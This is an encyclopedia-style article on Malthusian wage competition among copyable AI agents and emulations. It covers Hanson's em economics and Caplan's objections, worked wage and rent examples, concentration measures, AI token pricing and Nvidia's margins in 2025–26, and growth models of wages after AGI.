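# Malthusian competition among copyable AI agents and the distribution of power

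## Copyable workers, Malthus and the question of who holds power

Malthusian competition among copyable AI agents is a predicted economic condition in which AI workers multiply until a typical one earns only what it costs to run. It is named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it is limited by the food supply. The prediction rests on the fact that anyone who has a useful program can run a second copy for roughly the price of a second machine. If the program can do most of what a human worker does, the supply of workers no longer depends on births. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have tried to work out how this would affect wages and who would hold power. The question of power is harder, because a billion AI workers may be a billion independent parties or may all be run by a single company.

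### What it takes to copy an AI agent

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which a developer's computers adjust during training until the model is good at predicting text and completing tasks. Training is the expensive part, but the developer pays for it only once, because the result is a file that can be copied. Llama-2 7B, a small, older model from Meta, has about seven billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 14 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in about twenty minutes. The leading models are much larger but are copied in the same way. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages.

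A model's file does nothing until somebody loads it into the memory of suitable chips, and somebody has to pay for the chips, electricity and cooling for as long as the agent works. These payments are the copy's running cost, and the hardware and running time they buy are usually called compute. A copy, or instance, is one running example of a model, so files in storage don't count as copies. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study of how AI populations grow, counts in much the same way. In its count, duplicating weights, acquiring compute or restarting a system adds to the population only if it results in one more active system that can help add others.

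Human reproduction is slow by comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that a couple can produce only about one child a year and that a newborn takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Schooling and job training take years more, and every new worker has to learn from scratch. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, observed that software copies of human minds would skip all this. A copy of an experienced contract lawyer would have the original's skills and experience immediately. The two would then diverge as their experiences differed. In today's AI agents, the weights usually stay fixed during use, and copies diverge through the text, notes and files that each accumulates.

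AI populations could grow much faster than human ones. Bostrom suggests that a population of freely copying minds could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, one copy would become about a billion in 30 days. The same 30 doublings would take 750 years in a human population that doubled every 25 years. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this difference formally, with M generations of AI passing during each human generation. If AI numbers grow in the long run at a rate of at least γ per AI generation, they grow at a rate of at least M × γ per human generation. As an illustration, if M were 1,000 and the AI population grew by 1% in each AI generation, it would multiply more than 20,000-fold in one human generation.

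Building hardware to run a billion copies takes longer than copying a file a billion times, so Hanson expected the population of copies to grow only as fast as factories could make new hardware and someone would pay for it. A first burst of growth might not have to wait for the factories. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, describes a "compute overhang" in which there will be enough compute to run many digital minds by the time anyone can create one, partly because the machines used for training become free for other work.

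### Malthus's argument, and how rich societies got away from it

Malthus's reasoning has three steps. First, population can grow faster than the food supply. In the passage that the Modern History Sourcebook reprints, Malthus holds that population, "when unchecked, increases in a geometrical ratio", and subsistence only in an arithmetical one. If a population doubles every 25 years and the food supply grows by its original amount in each such period, then after two centuries there are 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. Second, whenever people have more than they need to survive and replace themselves, their numbers grow, and each additional person leaves less for everyone else. Third, the growth stops only at the Malthusian equilibrium, when typical income has fallen to subsistence, the level at which a population just maintains itself. A better plough or a new crop raises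 incomes for a while but eventually supports more people at the old standard of living.

Malthus's claim that output grows arithmetically is the weak part of his argument, since output in modern economies has grown geometrically. But the argument only requires that population can grow faster than output. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per head rises by about 2% a year. If the two rates are swapped, income per head falls by about 2% a year.

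For the past two centuries, output has grown faster than population. Oded Galor, an economist who studies long-run growth, treats the demographic transition as central. This is the fall in birth rates and population growth that has spread across the world since the end of the nineteenth century. Before the transition, population growth had risen to unprecedented rates and absorbed much of the gain from better technology and more capital. Afterwards, a larger share of the gain went into income per person.

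Bostrom gives two reasons why people did not go on having as many children as they could feed. Biological reproduction is slow, and most people have no great wish for descendants as such, because their inclinations evolved under older conditions and do not maximise offspring under present ones. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium and sees no guarantee that it will last. Hanson had made a similar observation ten years earlier. He worried that small minorities who prize very large families might come to dominate over enough generations, but judged that economic change was happening faster than that process.

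Neither brake does much to slow the copying of software. A copy has no childhood, and nobody has to want it as parents want a child. Someone only has to expect it to earn more than its running cost. Copying therefore continues until the pay for AI work falls to about that cost. Other brakes are not trivial, though. The owner of a model's weights may decline to run more copies, or a government may forbid them, and Bostrom's prediction explicitly assumes that society places no limit on reproduction.

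*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concludes from projections of compute growth that computing capacity is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds over the coming decades, and that in most cases there will be enough of it to meet consumer demand. Ample capacity mostly does not prevent a Malthusian outcome. If copying stops because nobody will pay the running cost of one more copy, the last copy already earns only enough to cover that cost. The barriers to adoption that the paper also mentions might more plausibly prevent it, since they could limit the number of copies while further ones would still pay for themselves.

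### From brain emulations to AI models

Most of this reasoning began with emulations, hypothetical software copies of particular human brains that would think and work as the original people would. Hanson, who then called such copies uploads, described how to make one. Engineers would take a brain apart, identify its small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), model how the state of each changes as it interacts with the others, record the connections, and run the whole model on a computer. They would not need to understand how intelligence works, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) shortened "emulation" to "em" and described in detail an economy in which ems do most of the work.

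The main ideas are older than today's AI agents. Hanson's 1994 essay made the argument about population and wages. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied selection to a space frontier where nobody enforces claims and the first to arrive keeps what it finds. Bostrom asked in 2004 whether competition among copies might eliminate most of what humans value. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that such competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

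Hanson's 1994 scenario assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI because AI would prove the harder problem. Instead, trained models already do a good deal of skilled work, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The arguments in the older literature that depend only on cheap copying still apply. Shulman saw this early, and the abstract of his January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, makes the argument about intelligent software in general. Arguments that depend on what the copies want are less secure. An emulation would have a person's memories and motives, and might own itself and bargain over pay, whereas a trained model is not copied from a person and usually belongs to a company.

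### Who or what holds the power

Because of that difference, counting the workers reveals little about how power is distributed. To measure the distribution, one has to choose a unit. The smallest candidate is the copy, which may control a budget, an account or machinery. The next is the lineage, which consists of all copies descended from one original, including modified descendants. (The corresponding unit for emulations is the "clan" of *The Age of Em*, all em copies of one original human.) The other candidates are owners, the people and companies that hold the weights or the hardware, and states, which can tax the owners, seize the machines or prohibit the copying.

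Suppose one company owns a model and the data centres that run a billion copies of it, and each copy's work sells for exactly its running cost, so no copy can save anything. Counting copies gives a billion equally poor workers, while counting lineages or owners gives one. If the company publishes the weights and a thousand firms each run a million copies, there are a thousand owners, but the copies are just as poor and still belong to one lineage. Dozens of unrelated lineages can also depend on one owner, if they all run on machines rented from a single cloud provider.

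Hanson expected copies to outnumber lineages quickly. Once a few contract lawyers were willing to copy themselves, the number of contract lawyers would rise, many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of one person. Across the whole em economy, *The Age of Em* has most wages going to the 1,000 most productive clans. A lineage of that size might not act as one party. In 1994, Hanson supposed that some families of copies would be very loyal and others would fight constantly.

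Who owns the servers can matter more to the distribution of power than numbers or ability. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on the social effects of human-like software minds, considers a rule that lets a server's owner run anything on it, including copies of people. Whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over that person. A lineage of copies might then make up most of the world's population and have no power.

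*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, but a world government on Earth would not if independent space colonies lay within reach. In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to a later book by Bostrom, describes this as a situation in which no single agent takes over.

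The terms "singleton" and "multipolar" don't specify how many lineages there are. Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does. Conversely, if two rival governments both staffed their offices with copies of the same model, the world would be multipolar but have only one lineage. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely in the long run, and has argued that only a singleton could keep selection from eroding what people value.

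### Losing ground, and how to measure it

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". In the first, one group takes over another's resources until the losers die out, which is the usual result in biology. In the second, the losers survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of total wealth keeps shrinking. For example, if a lineage keeps 1,000 machines while the world's total grows from 10,000 to ten million, its share falls from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent even though it has lost no machines.

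How bad the second outcome is depends on what the holdings are for. If they only have to keep their owner running, the absolute amount matters, and growth elsewhere does no harm. If the owner needs them for bargaining, bidding for scarce inputs or defence, their size relative to rivals' holdings matters. Bostrom doubts that a dwindling group could protect its property from much stronger competitors forever, so the second outcome may turn into the first. That step is a conjecture about law and force, and it does not follow from the arithmetic of growth.

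Two numbers make concentration comparable from case to case. One is the largest share, the fraction that the biggest lineage holds. The other is the effective number of lineages, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so the effective number N is the number of equal lineages that would be as concentrated as the actual mixture. Ten lineages with 10% each give a sum of squares of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and an effective number of 10. If one has 91% and nine have 1% each, the sum is 0.8281 + 0.0009 = 0.829, and the effective number is about 1.2. A plain count of survivors would still be ten in the second case, even though nine lineages have been outcompeted in the sense that their shares have shrunk.

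The two measures can disagree. If four lineages hold a quarter each, the effective number is 4. It is also almost 4 if one lineage holds half of everything and 5,000 others hold 0.01% each, even though the leader then holds as much as all the others combined. The results also depend on the unit counted and on what is being divided, which may be running copies, compute or income. For the company with a billion identical workers, the effective number is a billion if each copy counts separately and one if copies are grouped by owner.

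## How copying pushes the pay of AI labour down to its running cost

Each extra copy of an AI worker adds to the supply of labour, which lowers the price of every copy's work. Unless something stops them, owners keep adding copies until that price falls to the cost of running one. Hanson worked this out for brain emulations, and most of the reasoning also applies to models that companies own. But the argument depends on several conditions, and today's market for AI services meets only some of them.

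### A lawyer and her copies

In 1994 Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy will start with nothing. Hanson supposes that she agrees if the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. She may agree even if the copy starts in debt. When lawyers earn well above the minimum, a lender can pay for the new brain and body and the copy can repay the loan from its wages, so a lineage can grow without savings of its own.

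If the first copy pays off, the same reasoning applies to the next one. A lawyer will make more copies if she likes their company and fewer if she dislikes competing with them, but each lawyer has some lowest expected income at which she would still make another. Wages across the profession then fall to near the lowest income that any freely copying lawyer accepts.

Because AI workers can be copied, a small minority willing to work for low pay is enough to push wages down. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 emulated lawyers refuse to work for less than $5 an hour and one will work for $1. Copies of her can fill every post that the other 999 hold, whereas without copying she could do only one lawyer's work and would hardly affect the market. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

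Hanson saw two possible limits to copying. The limit of values is reached when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The limit of subsistence is reached when a lower standard of living would reduce a copy's productivity so much that it could not afford even that standard. Few people today would accept subsistence pay, so the limit of values would come first if values stayed fixed. Hanson expected values to shift quickly, partly because lenders would look for capable people with unusually pliable values, whose copies would be the most likely to repay. A company that owns a trained model doesn't need the model's consent to copy it, so the limit of values hardly applies to such models.

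### A worked example

Let N now stand for the number of running copies, and suppose that the hourly value of the last copy's work, in dollars, is

w(N) = 10 × (N / 1,000)^(−1/2)

Hardware and electricity cost $1 an hour per copy, however many copies there are. With 1,000 copies, the last one produces $10 of value an hour, so its owner makes a $9 profit. That value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so it falls to $5 at 4,000 copies and $1 at 100,000, where adding another copy would lose money. Because the copies are interchangeable, no customer will pay more for the first than for the last, so all 100,000 earn $1 an hour.

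Pay per copy has fallen by 90%, but the copies' combined earnings have risen from $10,000 to $100,000 an hour, so pay can fall while the industry grows. The shape of the demand curve affects how many copies there will be, but not what each one finally earns. If the exponent were −1 instead of −1/2, copying would stop at 10,000 copies, and each would still earn $1 an hour.

Hanson gave a fuller formula in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for a type of job has to cover the hardware, an equal share of the training bill for each trained copy, and any premium needed to draw a second capable em into competition with the first. If training costs $1 million and 100,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, training adds half a cent to the hourly wage. If the job needs only ten copies, it adds $50. Work in small specialities could therefore stay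 expensive even if copying were free.

In the summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are competing for jobs. In the example, "near subsistence" pay could therefore be as high as about $4. In a passage of the book reprinted by the economics website Econlib, most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy also disappears, because the best workers are as easy to copy as any others. Employers would hire more lawyers, who are now expensive, and fewer janitors.

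### What the result depends on

Pay falls to running cost only if someone is free to make more copies. In the example, a law limiting copies to 10,000 would keep pay at $3.16, and a minimum wage of $2 would stop copying at 25,000. Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage would put a jurisdiction at a competitive disadvantage, and that the higher the minimum, the more eagerly businesses would evade it with hidden copies. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) expected that only "very draconian intervention globally" could prevent the fall in wages. This is a judgement about how well governments can police computing, and it doesn't follow from supply and demand.

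Manufacturers also have to be able to supply more hardware at a steady price. If they can't, copies still end up earning only their running cost, but that cost rises as owners bid against each other for machines.

Copying pushes pay down to running cost only if the copies are close substitutes for one another and for the workers they displace. Hanson's 1994 essay lists several reasons why they might not be. Members of a large family of copies would think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. Most learning happens on the job, so new workers take time to fit in. Where copies can't replace workers, pay can even rise. If a model can do legal research but can't appear in court, research becomes cheap, each barrister can take on more cases, and barristers may earn more.

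Finally, pay falls to running cost only if nobody can restrict the number of copies for profit. A single company that controlled all the copies in the example would make an hourly profit of N × (w − 1). This peaks at $25,000, with 25,000 copies and pay of $2. The company could still sell the work of each further copy for nearly $2, but doing so would lower the price of its other copies' work by enough to wipe out the gain. This restraint weakens quickly as rivals are added. The table assumes equal suppliers, each of which chooses how many copies to run while taking the others' numbers as given.

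| Independent suppliers | Copies running | Hourly pay per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | $2.00 |
| 2 | 56,250 | $1.33 |
| 10 | 90,250 | $1.05 |
| Very many | 100,000 | $1.00 |

If the suppliers instead undercut each other on price for identical work, two would be enough to bring pay down to $1.

Hanson foresaw this exception. Some families of uploads might centralise the decision about how many copies to make, and sell their labour well above its marginal cost to recover the cost of training. Such a family would have to trust its members to obey and guard against theft, since anyone who stole one copy could make millions more. A developer that keeps its model's weights secret already has central control over copying. It can keep the price above marginal cost until a rival offers a close substitute or somebody steals the weights.

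### The same mechanism in a growing economy

The example takes everything except the number of copies as fixed. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put copyable workers into a standard model of economic growth, in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

H is human labour, and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace humans. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much each input contributes.

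At first, intelligent machines cost too much and U is zero. Human wages are then proportional to output per person, so they rise as the economy grows, and cheaper computers help because they make human workers more productive. Once the machines are cheap enough to pay for themselves, investors can spend a dollar either on ordinary computers or on machine workers, and they move money between the two until both earn the same return. That ties the wage to the cost of owning a computer, which is

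wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer

The second term in the brackets accounts for the value a machine loses while its owner holds it. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. A $10,000 machine then has to earn about $4,500 a year. Two years later an equivalent machine costs $5,000 and has to earn only half as much, so wages have halved too.

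Hanson also calculated that output grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers and by 45% with them, assuming that α is 0.25, β is 0.5, γ is 0.02, the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1% a year. The machine population would have to more than double every year for pay to fall by half every two years in an economy growing by 45% a year.

In this model human wages can rise for a long time before they fall, which may be why two centuries of mechanisation haven't settled the question. They can also keep rising if people will pay extra for certain services to be done by a human. If such jobs kept α at 0.05 for human labour, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would rise with world output. This exception protects people in those jobs but doesn't raise the pay of the copies.

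### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, criticised *The Age of Em* in a series of posts. In one, on Econlib (2016), he called the book's reasoning not very rigorous and attacked its arguments by analogy. Hanson often infers that ems would behave in some way because humans do, but also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, most of the book's detail about em society would be wrong.

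A later post on Econlib explained how this could happen. Humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. They could also learn exactly how hard a given mind can work by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives and measuring the results. Employers would then not need to pay generously to get that effort. *Robin's Turing Test*, another of Caplan's replies, adds that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners spend less on forcing them to comply.

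Hanson answered in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people in modern jobs are not robot-like, and asked Caplan for studies showing otherwise. At Hanson's invitation, Caplan had checked five random pages of the book and judged them 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% wrong from the same verdicts, and half of the disagreements came from the assumption about docility. Hanson also argued that slavery earns little when free workers already accept subsistence pay. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes a historical version of this argument, which holds that enslaving a man is pointless unless his free wage would be well above the cost of his upkeep. By the same logic, a high minimum wage for ems would make it more tempting to enslave them.

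Hanson's argument is stronger than Caplan's for present-day workers, but today's professionals can quit, and a copy in Caplan's scenario can't. Copying pushes wages down to running cost whether or not the copies are docile, because a docile copy that receives nothing beyond its hardware costs its owner as much as a free one that will work for exactly its running cost. Caplan accepted this mechanism and wrote that the Malthusian model, a failure for biological humans, "finally comes into its own" once minds can be copied. Docility does change who controls the number of copies. Free ems might make copies against the interests of their lineage, while obedient ones multiply only when their owner wishes. If Caplan is right that copies would be docile, a dominant owner would find it easier to stop at 25,000 copies and keep the price at $2.

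Caplan also thought Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month was absurd, because zoning rules, shortages of natural resources and ordinary mishaps would slow everything down. This is a strong objection to the speed of the forecast growth. But although slow construction would delay the 100,000th copy, there could still be as many copies as the available machines can run.

### Could hardware or demand outrun copying?

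Pay would stay above running cost if usable hardware kept appearing faster than anyone could fill it with AI workers. This is hard to sustain, because loading a model onto an idle machine takes minutes, while building the machine takes months. Finding useful work for a copy and fitting it into a business is more likely to cause delay. During that delay, the copies already in place can earn more than they cost to run, but other suppliers can compete for the same jobs. Cheaper hardware wouldn't keep pay up either. If the running cost in the example fell from $1 to 50 cents, copying would continue until there were 400,000 copies and pay had fallen to 50 cents.

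As long as machines are available at a steady price, extra demand for copyable workers raises their numbers and leaves their pay where it was. This answers a more promising objection, that demand for labour might keep up with the number of workers, as it has in rich countries since Malthus, because new products and cheaper services could make each worker more valuable. Suppose demand rises so much that the work of every copy in the example becomes ten times as valuable. With 100,000 copies, pay jumps from $1 to $10. Copying then resumes until there are 10 million copies and pay is back at $1. Human workers gained from rising demand because nobody could produce more of them at short notice.

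The research group Epoch AI makes a related argument about human wages. If production needs a scarce input that investment can't quickly increase, adding workers lowers what each one contributes, until wages barely cover the cost of sustaining labour. Sustaining AI that can fully replace human workers would probably cost less than a human needs to survive. In the short term, the scarce input might be physical capital, if AI workers are easier to add than factories. The argument is weaker if people keep finding jobs that AI can't do, or that customers don't want it to do.

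### AI services in 2025 and 2026

The nearest thing to a wage for a model that a company owns is the price customers pay for its work. Providers usually charge by the token, which is typically a short word or part of a longer one. The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. In a 2025 analysis of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline of between 5-fold and 10-fold a year for the most cost-effective models between April 2024 and November 2025. It measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, to account for newer models often using many more tokens to reach an answer.

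Falling prices alone don't show that pay is approaching running cost, because running cost is falling too. If a task used to sell for $10 and cost $5 to run, and now sells for $1 and costs 50 cents, the seller still charges twice its cost. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the fall in price. They expected open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, to sell for little more than the cost of the chips, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The price trend for open models should then mostly reflect technical progress, and any faster fall among closed models should reflect shrinking margins. They estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year, a larger effect than either cheaper hardware or competition. This suggests that prices have fallen mostly because running costs have fallen.

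Open-weight models still limit what closed providers can charge, because even customers who never switch to one can threaten to. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese company that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. The limit is looser in practice because moving an agent to another provider means adapting the software that connects the model to the agent's tools.

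The gap between price and running cost is hard to measure because the companies rarely publish their costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares the prices of two models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% below the $15 that OpenAI charged for o1, and Du concludes that the high price reflected market power. If the two models cost the same to run and R1 at least broke even, o1 was selling for at least 27 times its running cost. But R1 may have been much cheaper to run, and it may have sold at a loss, since *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes providers with spare capacity selling below marginal cost to win customers. The comparison is reasonable evidence that o1 carried a markup, but it can't establish its size.

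The price of last year's AI ability falls sharply, but the newest ability stays expensive. Du found that the prices of the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models showed no clear trend. Some of that contrast comes from Du's method, which sorted models partly by price and counted as flagships those above $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship that became much cheaper could drop out of the group. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

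Competition has increased over the same period. Du's figures imply that the effective number of suppliers rose from about 2.2 in early 2023 to 4.8 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. In the worked example, this change would lower average pay from about $1.30 to $1.12. Real providers can charge further above running cost than the example implies, because their best models are not interchangeable, and they also have training costs to recover. Across 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price, which fits the training term in Hanson's formula, though the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

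The data firm YipitData reported that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, fell by about 15% in the first three months of 2026. Part of that fall came from users choosing cheaper models and reusing stored text, so list prices fell by less. How long a developer can charge well above running cost for an ability depends mainly on how soon others can match it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by a few months to a year, which leaves the developer about that long to earn back what it spent on training.

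## Who collects the surplus when AI labour earns only its running cost

When 100,000 copies each sell their work for $1 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run, neither the copies nor their owners make a profit. In the earlier example, the copies' work is worth a total of $200,000 an hour, but buyers pay only $100,000 for it. Buyers keep the other $100,000, either as cheap services or as higher profits for businesses that own something the copies need, such as land or factories.

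If an input is scarce, its owner can take part of the surplus by charging more than the input costs to supply. Economists call the difference rent. Copying can make labour abundant, but this only changes which owners collect rent.

### Why income goes to whatever stays scarce

The classic theory of rent comes from the English economist David Ricardo, who published his main work in 1817. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Capital* (2018) quotes Thomas Piketty's account, which says that Ricardo extended Malthus's model and worried most about how land prices and rents would change over the long run.

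Suppose three fields need the same amount of work and yield 10, 8 and 6 sacks of grain. Labourers who can find nothing better than the poorest field will work any of them for 6 sacks, so the owner of the best field keeps 4 and the owner of the next keeps 2. If the population grows until someone has to farm a field that yields 4 sacks, labourers everywhere earn 4, and the original fields bring their owners 6, 4 and 2. The owners gain without doing anything extra, because good land is scarce and labour is plentiful.

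When workers can be copied, the equivalent of land is whatever people can't copy or build quickly. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss what that might be. One candidate is the "relational sector", work that customers value because a human does it. Others are chips, electricity, land and the models themselves.

### The example with scarce hardware

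If there are only 20,000 slots (a slot is the hardware and electricity that run one copy), the formula for the value of the last copy's work gives 10 × 20^(−1/2), or about $2.24 an hour. Running another copy would be profitable at any lower rent, so bidders push the price of a slot up to $2.24. The copy's pay has more than doubled, but so has its running cost, so it still keeps nothing. Each slot costs its owner $1 an hour to provide, so owners collect a rent of $1.24 per slot, or about $24,700 an hour in total. The buyers' gain falls from $100,000 an hour to about $44,700. The remaining $30,600 is lost because 80,000 copies that could have done worthwhile work aren't running.

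The slot owners collect the rent here because many suppliers of copies are bidding against one another. If a single company has the only good model and the slots belong to many rival firms, the company can offer each firm barely more than $1 and keep the $1.24. It would still fill every slot, since without the limit it would choose to run 25,000 copies. If one company has the model and another has all the slots, they have to bargain, and the price could be anywhere between $1 and $2.24.

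Giving the copies a legal right to their wages would not help them much. A free copy that rents its slot pays out everything it earns, while one that owns its slot keeps $1.24 an hour. Copies could become owners if they were allowed to save while they were few and well paid, and bought slots before slots became scarce.

Rent on hardware also attracts builders. If anyone can add a slot for $1 an hour, people will keep adding slots until there are 100,000 and the rent is gone. Hardware rent therefore lasts only while something slows or restricts building, unlike land rent, which can last because nobody can make much more land.

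### Chips, power, land and weights

A data-centre owner may have to pass its rent on to a supplier. Suppose 60 cents of the original $1 pays for the chip. If only one company makes suitable chips, it can raise its price until the chip costs $1.84 an hour, when the data centre just breaks even at $2.24. If chips are plentiful but there is only enough electricity for 20,000 copies, the gain goes to whoever controls the power supply or the sites already connected to it. A site with unusually cheap power earns rent just as Ricardo's best field does.

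Owners of land and other natural resources do not yet collect much of the surplus. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which applies Piketty's ideas about inequality to an automated economy, Trammell and Patel put the natural-resource share of world income at about 5% and see few signs of a rise. Land in Montana is still cheap enough that the price of a median US house buys more than 400 acres of pasture. Trammell and Patel expect the natural-resource share to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

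Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so their scarcity depends on secrecy and law. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) calls what inventors earn beyond the cost of inventing "innovator rents". When many equally able groups can try to invent something, competition drives the expected rent to zero, although a few winners may still become very rich. The rent lasts if only a few groups can try. It can last even when a rival could match the invention, because the rival knows that the incumbent would cut prices to marginal cost and that it could not then recover its development costs.

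### Who was making the money in 2026

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, makes the clearest large profits in the AI supply chain. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it made $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion, with a gross margin of 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that margin, customers pay about four times what the products cost to make. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, coincidentally almost the same fraction that the slot owners keep in the example.

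Part of this is a return on years of chip design and software development, which the production cost excludes, rather than rent. But revenue doubled in a year at a price four times production cost, which is consistent with a seller whose customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

Supply appears to be responding. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia also forecast a gross margin of 71–72% for the next quarter. That would still put prices at about three and a half times production cost, so competition and new capacity would have to shrink the margin a great deal before the rent disappeared.

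Nvidia's sales are costs for companies further along the supply chain. The largest data-centre operators bought $60.1 billion of its products in the quarter, and smaller AI clouds and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. A cloud company profits from these machines only if it can rent them out for more than they cost before newer ones make them obsolete. Its overall profits are a poor measure of its return on the machines, because they also include ordinary hosting and storage. Model developers must cover training costs from their markup on the newest abilities. The strongest evidence of economic rent in 2026 is therefore in chips, where many customers compete for a single seller's output.

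### What happens if AI workers can build everything they need

Chip shortages may not last once AI workers can design chips and build factories and power stations. Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would still be scarce. In their model, output depends on capital and labour, and machines are perfect substitutes for human workers. Each additional machine worker earns what it adds to output but lowers the pay of all existing labour, and the owners of other inputs gain exactly what labour loses. If investors can build more capital in step with the machine workers, human wages eventually return to their earlier level, while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If production also needs land or something else that nobody can make, wages fall and the owners of that fixed input collect all the rents.

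Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out a case in which compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. It assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Employing a person then saves the compute that a machine would need for the same job, and in the long run

wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

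Both terms settle at fixed levels, so wages stop rising while output keeps growing. Some people may keep working in jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, but their pay can't rise above that fixed wage, because it would then be worthwhile to automate the job.

If replacing a person takes 10^16 operations per second, the low end of a range that Restrepo gives for the human brain, then replacing all eight billion people takes 8 × 10^25. Once the world's computers can do 100 times that, or 8 × 10^27, wages make up at most about 1% of output, even if nobody's pay has fallen. This may describe a distant future, because it requires eight million times today's computing capacity, which Restrepo puts at 10^21 operations per second.

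Restrepo also shows that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI, because workers could otherwise do better by withdrawing into an economy of their own. As Restrepo acknowledges, this argument fails if these workers would have to compete with AI for land or energy. The model also takes the growth of compute as given and does not calculate the cost of building it. If chips were cheap and anyone could make them, much of the income that goes to compute would pay for building and replacing machines rather than being rent.

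Land has a central place in Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. Output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where A is technology, L is human and AI labour, K is capital, and W is land or any other input that investment can't increase. If labour and capital both grow x-fold while technology stands still, wages change by a factor of x^(−c). In this formula c is also the share of income that goes to land. With c at 0.05, close to the present share of natural resources, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital lowers wages by only about 29%, and modest technical progress would make up the loss. With c at 0.3, the same expansion lowers them by 87%.

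Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years, but expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. A host of the podcast Empiricrafting was more hopeful, putting the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70%, then at 71% after considering Restrepo's paper. The models can't settle this disagreement, which is mostly about how long technical progress can offset the scarcity of land and energy.

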